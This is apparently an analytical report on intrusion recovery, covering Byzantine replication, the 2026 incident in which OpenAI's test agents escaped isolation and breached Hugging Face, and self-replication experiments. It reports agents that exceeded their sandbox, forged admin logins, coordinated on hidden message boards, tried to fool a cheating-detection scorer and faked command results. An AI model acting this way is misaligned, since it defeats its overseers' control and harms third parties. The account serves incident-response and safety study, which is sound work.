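Byzantine-fault-tolerant replication by itself protects a system only until an intruder has compromised a third of the replicas, which a patient one may manage in a few years. Castro and Liskov therefore added proactive recovery, which restores each replica at regular intervals, even when nobody suspects it has been compromised. The system can then survive any number of compromises over the years, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within the same short window, which can be a few minutes long. A file system built this way ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary ones.

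An intruder can try to lengthen the window by flooding the system with traffic. Castro and Liskov (2000) warned in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* that the window may grow during such a denial-of-service attack.

### When one exploit works on every replica

Suppose an intruder has a 0.1% chance of compromising any given server in a day, and the defender restores all servers every night. A single server has a 31% chance of at least one compromise in a year. For a group of four, what matters is whether the intruder gets two or more on the same day. If the compromises are independent, the chance of that is

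1 − 0.999⁴ − 4 × 0.001 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.000006

per day, or about 0.2% in a year. The group is roughly 140 times safer than the single server.

But if all four servers run the same software, an intruder who finds a flaw in it can use the same exploit on all of them. The intruder then takes over the whole group on the day they would have taken over one server, and the yearly risk goes back to 31%. Castro and Liskov acknowledged that replication has little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. The nightly restoration doesn't help much either, because it puts back the same flawed software and the intruder can run the exploit again in the morning.

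The usual remedy is to make the replicas different. They can have different administrators, locations and settings, and run different programs that do the same job. This is expensive and only partly effective. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's earlier work, notes that separate teams of developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. An intruder can get around diversity more simply by stealing credentials, since one administrator's password may open all the servers.

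Replication also does little to protect secrecy. A compromised replica can't change the group's answer, but it can copy whatever it stores. The design would not have helped OPM, whose intruder only needed to read the files.

### Resetting on suspicion

Proactive recovery restores healthy servers as often as compromised ones, which is wasteful. The alternative is to reset servers only when there are signs of trouble. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that resetting in advance is best if a failure would be catastrophic and resets sometimes don't work. If resets always work, waiting may be just as good. Both results assume that the defender detects every attempt immediately, and the choice is less clear with realistic detectors.

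Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, combined the two approaches in a system called TOLERANCE. A controller on each server uses security alerts to keep a running estimate of the probability that an intruder has compromised it. Suppose the estimate is 10%, and then a burst of alerts arrives that is five times as likely on a compromised server as on a healthy one. The estimate rises to

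(5 × 0.1) / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

Hammar and Stadler prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best rule is to restore the server once the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how the operator weighs slow recovery against unnecessary recovery. It rises shortly before a scheduled restoration, when waiting makes sense.

They tested the system with ten types of intrusion on a cluster of 13 machines. These are the results when the service started with three servers:

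| Recovery rule | Share of time the service worked correctly | Average delay before recovery started |
|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes |
| Never | 8% | No recovery |

Nearly all the benefit comes from having any recovery at all. Using alerts cuts the delay to between a quarter and a sixth of the delay under a fixed schedule, and reduces *D* in the clean-share formula, but it adds only a few percentage points of correct service. With nine servers, the difference in correct service almost disappears. Still, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which also covers TOLERANCE, notes that earlier systems of this type relied on timers or simple rules, so using alerts was an advance.

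Hammar and Stadler acknowledge two weaknesses. The system depends on how well the alerts separate intrusions from normal activity, and an attacker could trigger a flood of false alerts to make it restore servers constantly. A quiet intruder with a valid login, who may cause no alerts at all, seems at least as dangerous. The controllers also have to be out of the intruder's reach. Hammar and Stadler assume this because the controllers run in a separate, protected part of each machine.

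They also assume that compromises are independent, because the servers are in different places and run different software. Their own test shows that independence is hard to arrange, since six of the ten server types ran the same version of Debian Linux and three had a weak password on the same remote login service.

Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, dropped the independence assumption. In their model, the probability that a healthy replica fails in the next step is

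*p*(1 + *m*)

up to a maximum of 1, where *p* is its basic failure rate and *m* is the number of failed replicas it shares a weakness with. If *p* is 5% and two such replicas have failed, the probability is 15%. Their method handled systems of up to 70 replicas and cost less than the recovery rules in current use.

This is more realistic, but the dependence between replicas is still weak. If *p* is 1% and four of the five replicas have failed, the model gives the fifth only a 5% chance of failing in the next step. The true chance is close to 100% if the intruder has an exploit that works on all five.

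Both models also assume that restoring a server always removes the intruder from it. FIRESTARTER shows that removal depends on how the defender restores the server. Restoring a server also doesn't invalidate a stolen signing key.

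## OpenAI, July 2026: AI agents that regained access after a cleanup

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced a server that AI agents had taken over, and about 47 hours later agents were using the replacement to reach the internet. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, that let it act on a computer. OpenAI was running these agents itself to measure how well its models could hack.

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. It is a company's description of its own failure, and independent reviewers have checked only part of it. (Times below are in UTC.)

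### The alert of 27 June

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Agents got past this isolation by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages and was one of the few services they could reach.

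The trouble had begun during training in May, when agents started leaving each other notes on the server. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the report, an internal team saw some of this late that month, along with forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. Three days later, they were running their own commands on it.

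On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, so it continued.

The usual argument for waiting is that acting early could warn the intruder, which is partly why the US Office of Personnel Management held off in 2014. That argument doesn't apply here, because OpenAI could have ended every run at once, before any agent had time to react, at the loss of some test results. I suspect the on-call staff saw a test behaving oddly and didn't think of it as an intrusion. That mistake is easy to make when the test consists of hacking, but these agents were attacking things outside their assigned targets.

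Stopping the run would have contained the agents while someone looked for the two administrator accounts, though it would not have removed the accounts themselves. OpenAI might also have found the takeover eight days earlier.

### The cleanup of 5 and 6 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account that nobody had authorised, unfamiliar repositories, plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings. Together these meant that somebody had administrator-level control. The team then did the following:

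- took the server offline and preserved its storage
- revoked the agents' credentials
- brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after opening the incident
- stopped giving new research workloads the login they had all shared
- blocked the vulnerable paths the agents had used, and limited the kinds of request an agent could make
- reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory

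This was a good cleanup by the standards of the earlier cases. The team kept the evidence and closed the known way in. Replacing the whole server also removed the accounts and plug-ins, including any that nobody had found.

The rebuild also erased the message board, though OpenAI says this was a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. On-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, but the finding seems not to have reached those leaders. OpenAI already had the kind of evidence that is normally missing when scoping fails.

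At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. CISA's playbook tells responders to look for signs of re-entry before they start recovery, and these attempts look like one. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed them at the time. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### Back on the internet in two days

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website for tracking software bugs. That afternoon they started a new message board on the rebuilt server, storing their messages differently than before. On 13 July, agents exploited another flaw in Artifactory, stole the key it used to sign login tokens, and used it to forge tokens that gave them administrator access. By then they had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

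OpenAI got its next alert on 19 July and began stopping the runs that evening, more than 11 days after the agents had got back online. Between the rebuild and that evening, no agent had forbidden internet access for 14% of the time, and no agent had administrator control for 53% of the time. A company could honestly report either figure as the share of time the server was "clean", though one cycle is too little data to predict anything from.

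### What the first cleanup missed

Erasing the agents' notes did not erase what the model had learned. The agents that set up the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were working. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and some agents had completed theirs by probing surrounding systems or swapping information through improvised channels. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs, and thinks this probably made agents more likely to think of a message board later. If so, part of the foothold was in the model itself, and rebuilding servers would not remove it.

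The cleanup also left other flaws in the same software. OpenAI had blocked the path to administrator control that agents found in June, but in July they found at least three more flaws that nobody had known about. One got them to the internet, another let them tamper with stored software, and a third let them run code on the server. Patching works well against an intruder who has one good exploit, but much less well against agents that can find another within days. OpenAI was testing these agents on their ability to find flaws.

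The largest omission from the cleanup was the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the server, then on 7 July restarted the agents with the same kind of task and access to the same software. It could have left them switched off, an option that nearly every defender in the earlier cases lacked.

### Why they kept trying

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

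Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked on every task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and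 passed.

The cleanup did not remove the agents' reason for breaking out. A spy may give up on a target that has become too difficult, but an agent with an impossible task, a large budget and no acceptable way of giving up will probably try whatever it can reach, including a rebuilt server. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report that a task was broken, might have done more to prevent the return than another patch.

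The METR and Redwood investigation covers a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later, and they saw just one agent's record from before the rebuild. OpenAI's response, its planned repairs and the events of 19 July were outside their remit. OpenAI told them that the rebuild erased the old board, but they did not check this.

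They also had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long records to get through, so they relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes. In about 7% of the records, an agent had faked what some of its commands did. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. I think the terms matter less for the numbers above than for the cleanup, which no outsider has publicly assessed with comparable access.

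### 19 July: getting back in with somebody else's files

The agents that regained administrator control on 19 July came from a different internal model. Agents involved in the earlier attack had left the stolen signing key, in encrypted form, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in, along with the means of decrypting it and code for forging logins. The new agents found all three and used them to forge an administrator login that Artifactory accepted.

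The agents did not need an implant to regain access, because they could forge a new login at any time. As in the SolarWinds intrusion, deleting accounts would not have stopped the forgeries.

As far as OpenAI's timeline shows, agents first stole the key on 13 July, a week after the rebuild, so the 6 July cleanup could not have removed these particular files. OpenAI discovered the theft only while investigating the next alert. However, the first cleanup had left a server from which agents could steal a key and where they could leave it for others.

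Leftover information had kept the operation going throughout. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agent that started the main message board handed its research to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then directed hundreds of others. When a technical reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, its messages stayed on the board. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The 11 most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were all gone by then. The work slowed, but agents stole the key the next day, and a different model used it six days later.

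Human intruders share information too. At the Office of Personnel Management, one intruder may have passed stolen system documents to another. At OpenAI, by contrast, the files were almost the only link between the agents. No agent had to keep running from one week to the next, and those that regained access didn't have to know about the earlier ones.

OpenAI could have made these files useless by replacing the signing key. A scheduled replacement between 13 and 19 July would have worked even though nobody knew about the theft, which is the argument for regular resets in the FlipIt model. But it would have helped only until the agents stole the new key, because the flaw they had used on 13 July was still open.

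### After the alert

The alert on 19 July didn't stop the agents straight away. These are some of the entries in OpenAI's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine underneath Artifactory |
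| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a challenge they were actually assigned |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The company responded in five and a half hours, which would be fast against a human spy but gave the agents enough time to read hundreds of secrets and take over the machine the server ran on. They also gained administrator control of the cluster, the group of machines that ran the test environment. The company would probably have prevented most of this if it had been able to halt every hacking test at the first sign of trouble and investigate afterwards.

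In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and closed the routes to administrator control. OpenAI wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut the test environment's outbound connections. It later removed Artifactory from that environment, so agents there could not exploit any further flaws in it.

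OpenAI also had to clean up outside its own systems. Agents had used somebody's account at an outside storage service to hold stolen credentials and attack files. In late-July updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used four outside accounts during the Hugging Face attack. A later agent could have used files in places like these just as well as the ones in Artifactory.

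Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the stored files and contacted the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked to have the credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert had started the investigation, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to see how far the agents had gone.

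The company then turned to the models:

- By 23 July, staff had reported every workload using the internal research model's family as shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned.
- On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack, and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

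The late discovery of that checkpoint resembles Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials. It came six days after someone reported that everything had been shut down. OpenAI reports no harm from the checkpoint, but it needed more than a week to find every running copy, even though it owned the models, the computers and the records. The technical report doesn't make clear whether these shutdowns covered the separate model that got in on 19 July, which belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next public model, Astra.

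The second response was much better than the first because it removed the agents as well as repairing the server. OpenAI's account of it has gaps, though. For instance, the technical report doesn't mention replacing the 956 secrets, although it would be surprising if OpenAI had left them in use. OpenAI also kept the main model, encrypted and closed to its researchers, so what the model learned is contained but still exists. Keeping it is sensible if investigators may need it again.

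### How much of this was a failed response

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes several of the security firm's advisers. Jake Williams said that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but didn't add the monitoring needed to catch them doing it again. He called this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit thought that the published details put OpenAI "in a worse light" and that the company should have told other defenders what to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

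OpenAI concedes part of this. It writes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should" have. But it puts more weight on what made the incident unusual: agents that coordinated unexpectedly, flaws that nobody knew about, and tests that ran without the safeguards it gives its public products. As CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises it, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security.

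Williams seems to be right on the narrow point. OpenAI lists several new restrictions for 5 and 6 July but no new monitoring. Unknown flaws explain how the agents got out again on 8 July, but not why nobody noticed for 11 days on a server that the company knew agents had taken over the week before. Whether that amounts to negligence depends partly on what the July team had been told, which OpenAI says it is still reviewing.

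The alignment explanation is still useful because it points to a remedy that defenders against human intruders such as Velvet Ant don't have, which is to make the intruder less inclined to attack. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. But if a hundredfold drop had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

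OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it had already studied, and the alert might still have come a day or two after the agents were back on the internet. More important, an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI did have an alert on 27 June.

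On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders who get one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting one.

### The September recurrence

A real incident tested these changes on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was looking for information about a blogger. It also asked the chatbot how to reach the rest of the web.

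Detection was much faster than in July, when it took 11 days. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this breach within 15 minutes. But the system that should have shut down the run automatically didn't work, which left people unsure whether the run was meant to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If this counted as one of the most severe alerts, the delay was five times the limit OpenAI had set itself a month earlier.

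OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done further security testing. It also decided not to resume training that model.

Nothing published suggests that the September agent used anything left over from July. It was a new agent with a new task, and it found a new way out, so a perfect cleanup in July would not have prevented its escape. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. I think OpenAI creates the conditions for another escape whenever it trains a capable model on hard tasks, so it can't treat the problem as one intrusion with an end date.

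The September incident may also have been larger than OpenAI disclosed. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when he published his article.

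## Hugging Face, July 2026: recovery while the source of the attack was still running

Hugging Face cut the agents off from its network on 13 July 2026 without knowing who was running them. OpenAI was running them but didn't know they had attacked anyone. It began stopping the evaluations on the evening of 19 July and blocked them altogether the next day. For about six days, Hugging Face was restoring its systems while the source of the attack was still active on computers it couldn't reach.

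Most victims of a skilled intruder are in the same position. This case is unusual because both companies later published accounts, so outsiders can compare the victim's repairs with what the attackers still held.

### Detection over a weekend

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed for about two and a half days. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days because it began outside Hugging Face's network. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected its wording to separate the two periods.

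Responders had very little time. OpenAI found that the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code in one place to controlling machines in several clusters.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a language model that sorts security alerts, and says that connecting several signals revealed the compromise. The company's second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and was apparently less flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had picked up signs of the agents, but nothing raised the priority of those alerts or connected them early enough.

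The two accounts are compatible if the connection came late. One repair was to ensure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that nobody got such an alert promptly that Saturday.

### Closing the ways in

The agents had got in through the software that processes user-uploaded datasets. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the two flaws that let a malicious dataset run code there. It couldn't block the attackers instead, because it didn't know who they were and its business depends on accepting datasets from strangers.

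OpenAI later described another technique, which made one of Hugging Face's machines leak part of its memory without running any code. The 16 July disclosure doesn't mention that technique, so it's unclear whether Hugging Face had dealt with it by then.

### Was a third of the infrastructure rebuilt?

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had removed the attacker's foothold from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It didn't say how many it rebuilt.

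The figure of about a third comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report by an industry group. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reposted news article, explains why the rebuild was so large. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code all over the infrastructure, and these looked very much like rootkits. Whenever the team was unsure, it rebuilt the system from a clean image, and in many cases tore down whole clusters.

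This is compatible with Hugging Face's own disclosure if the third includes many machines that were only suspect. Rob Lee, one of the post-mortem's authors, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that the team at Hugging Face had reviewed the report. So the company presumably accepts the figure, but it should still be treated as rough:

- Neither Lee nor Red Sky Alliance explains what it is a third of. Machines, clusters and computing capacity could give very different answers.
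- The post-mortem's timing doesn't match Hugging Face's. It describes a quiet third day and intense activity on the fourth and last, whereas Hugging Face counted the most actions on 11 July, the third of five dates.
- OpenAI's count of confirmed damage can't be converted into a share. It lists 41 dataset-processing workers on which agents ran code, but not how many Hugging Face had.

Tearing down clusters was probably justified even where the evidence was thin. The agents had stolen a shared credential that gave them administrator control of several clusters because of a configuration mistake. Such an intruder can change the settings that determine what every machine in a cluster runs, so replacing individual machines might not be enough. Owners of infected Cisco firewalls faced a similar choice, but a company that already builds its machines from standard images can replace them far more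 cheaply.

Rebuilding helps only if the images are clean, and the agents had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that they altered a private repository and proposed a change that set off an automated build, but nobody merged the change or released anything from it. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images (the ready-made software its machines run) and found that they matched their expected fingerprints. NIST's 2025 guidance recommends this kind of check before restoration. Without it, the rebuild might have installed the attackers' code on a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

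### New credentials with less power

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, then began what it called a "broader precautionary rotation of secrets". The disclosure doesn't list the systems the wider rotation covered.

Hugging Face had many credentials to replace. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 attempts on its credential stores, but the agents read another stored object that contained 136 keys. OpenAI reports that the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. The agents had also copied a signing key and used it to forge logins, so Hugging Face had to replace that key as well as any passwords.

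Some of the credentials belonged to users. One agent had found 14 of them in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

A new credential with the same rights as the old one is just as dangerous if somebody steals it. Hugging Face therefore also restricted what an intruder could do from a single foothold. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. According to noze, it also stopped ordinary workloads from contacting the service that gives machines their cloud credentials. The agents had used that service to move from one program to the machine it ran on.

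### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had done in order to decide what to rebuild and replace. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of how it worked this out:

1. The agents had taken over a code-testing application on another company's cloud service and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it.
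2. The team matched the log entries to the commands the agents had typed and the answers they had submitted to their test.
3. It compared these with Hugging Face's own records from the affected machines.
4. It used an AI model to decode most of the data that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces.

Hugging Face could recover records of about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. Some actions may be missing, so the real total is probably higher. The count includes 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

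Few victims are lucky enough to recover logs from the attackers' base, as happened here. Doing so was also risky by the standards of the 2020 advisory from five governments, which warned that touching an intruder's servers can alert the intruder. Hugging Face was already shutting the agents out, so it had less to lose by alerting them.

Decoding the logs helped with the cleanup as well as with reconstructing the attack. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets in them, and that the team found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. A rotation based on the ordinary search would have missed those secrets unless the precautionary rotation happened to include them. The agents often left their encryption keys behind, which made the decoding easier.

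Lee warns that the logs also contained long passages the agents had written to themselves, and that some of the apparent evidence was misleading. He concludes that rebuilding from known good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that an AI may have partly invented. Hugging Face did both, which seems wiser, because rebuilding replaces the machines but only the reconstruction can show which keys were stolen.

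### Why hosted models wouldn't help

Reading that many log entries by hand would have taken too long, so Hugging Face first tried leading AI models hosted by other companies. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

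The filters were working roughly as their makers intended. A responder asking what a piece of attack code does may send exactly the same text as an attacker trying to improve it, and the text doesn't show which of them sent it.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no provider could refuse the work. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, the stolen credentials in the logs also didn't go to another company while some might still have worked. Hugging Face estimated that using AI cut the analysis from days to hours.

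Lee advises companies to test such a model before they need one, rather than rely on asking a provider for an exception. An exception agreed in advance might prevent refusals, but the company would still be sending its secrets to an outsider during a break-in. Smaller victims may have to rely on a provider anyway, because a large model needs expensive hardware, which Hugging Face already had. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

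### Two investigations, one incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI enquired as a customer the next day, but that didn't settle the question.

The connection came through the credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about those it had found in the outside storage account, three things matched:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.
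- **A hostname.** The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **The storage account.** Hugging Face had come across the same account at the same outside service.

The credentials alone would not have proved much, because some of those the agents used were publicly available online and two unrelated attackers could have found the same one. OpenAI wrote only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname was much better evidence because it pointed to a particular server at OpenAI.

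Hugging Face seems to have had the hostname without realising whose it was. Its disclosure of 16 July included no technical traces that other companies could look for in their systems. If OpenAI had seen the hostname on 17 July, it might have stopped its agents two days earlier, before they read hundreds of OpenAI's secrets. Publishing such details can warn an attacker, but Hugging Face could have shared them privately with companies that contacted it.

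### Why the agents didn't come back

No public report seems to describe the agents getting back into Hugging Face after 13 July. OpenAI switched the agents off six days later, so the lack of reports can be evidence about the quality of the recovery only for those six days.

Even in those six days the agents may not have been trying very hard. Hugging Face's daily counts, as noze gives them, show activity falling before the cut-off:

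| Date | Recovered actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

The fall on 12 July fits the sudden stop of many agents at OpenAI early that day. The remaining agents may also have found most of what they were looking for, since they had reached five datasets that seemed to contain material related to their tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

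Hugging Face's logs could probably show how much each measure contributed:

| If this kept the agents out | The logs after 13 July should show |
|---|---|
| New credentials | Failed logins with the old ones |
| Closed flaws | Malicious datasets that no longer worked |
| Rebuilt machines | No remaining malicious program checking for commands, though earlier copies had done so every five seconds |
| Loss of interest | No attempts of any kind |

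Neither company appears to have published such records. The third row would be hard to interpret anyway, because blocking the network connection could also have stopped traffic from a program that was still there. CrowdStrike has helped OpenAI check what its agents did in both networks, but the public record is still not enough to distinguish between the four explanations.

The evidence is best for the new credentials. Copies of Hugging Face's keys were still in the outside storage account on 20 July, a week after the cut-off, and Hugging Face could not delete them. At least two no longer worked. OpenAI's account of the exchange doesn't make clear how many others there were, or whether Hugging Face had replaced those too. By contrast, the stolen signing key that agents had reused at OpenAI the day before still worked.

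## Self-copying AI agents: what eradication would have to remove

As of November 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have copied itself onto other people's computers and kept running there beyond its developer's control. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents have already broken out of their own systems and into other people's, but that a full escape remains hypothetical.

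The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not escape in this sense, because the models behind them ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off. A self-copying agent would also copy its model to other computers, where the copies would keep running even if the developer shut down all of its own machines.

The evidence that this hasn't happened yet is indirect. After Claude models reached outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. But a copy running on a stranger's computer wouldn't leave records at Anthropic. In November 2026, after failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligent AI was responsible. IBTimes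 UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug.

### What the tests measured

RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tests the abilities an AI model would need to copy itself. Black, Stickland and colleagues built it from 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up on new computers and staying there for long periods. They tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat, though the models completed many of the steps involved. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually succeeded at least once when given ten attempts at a task.

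AISI later reported that success rates on replication-related tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. It cautioned that success in simplified tests doesn't mean a model would succeed under real-world conditions. RepliBench also scores each ability separately, so a model could do well on all four and still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

Three experiments in 2026 combined the steps. Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into a server and start a working copy of itself there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks, and released it in a sealed network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic looked at cheap household devices (*AI models may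 be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026).

| Experiment | Task | Result | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Break into one server and start a working model on it | 33% for Qwen3.6-27B copying itself, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 copying a different model | One simple flaw per target, no defences, and the target's address supplied |
| Guan and colleagues | Spread through 33 machines in seven days | 20.4 machines on average over 15 runs | A deliberately vulnerable network |
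| Zhou and Freeman | Install a small model on eight simulated Android devices | All eight in four trials, seven in the fifth | An open debugging port, and a much larger model in charge |

In the test where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%, it copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because Claude's own weights stay on its provider's servers. The percentages also leave out runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6 to about 72% and GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%. The trend is harder to dismiss, because Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, scored only 6% on the same test.

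Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. In a longer series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

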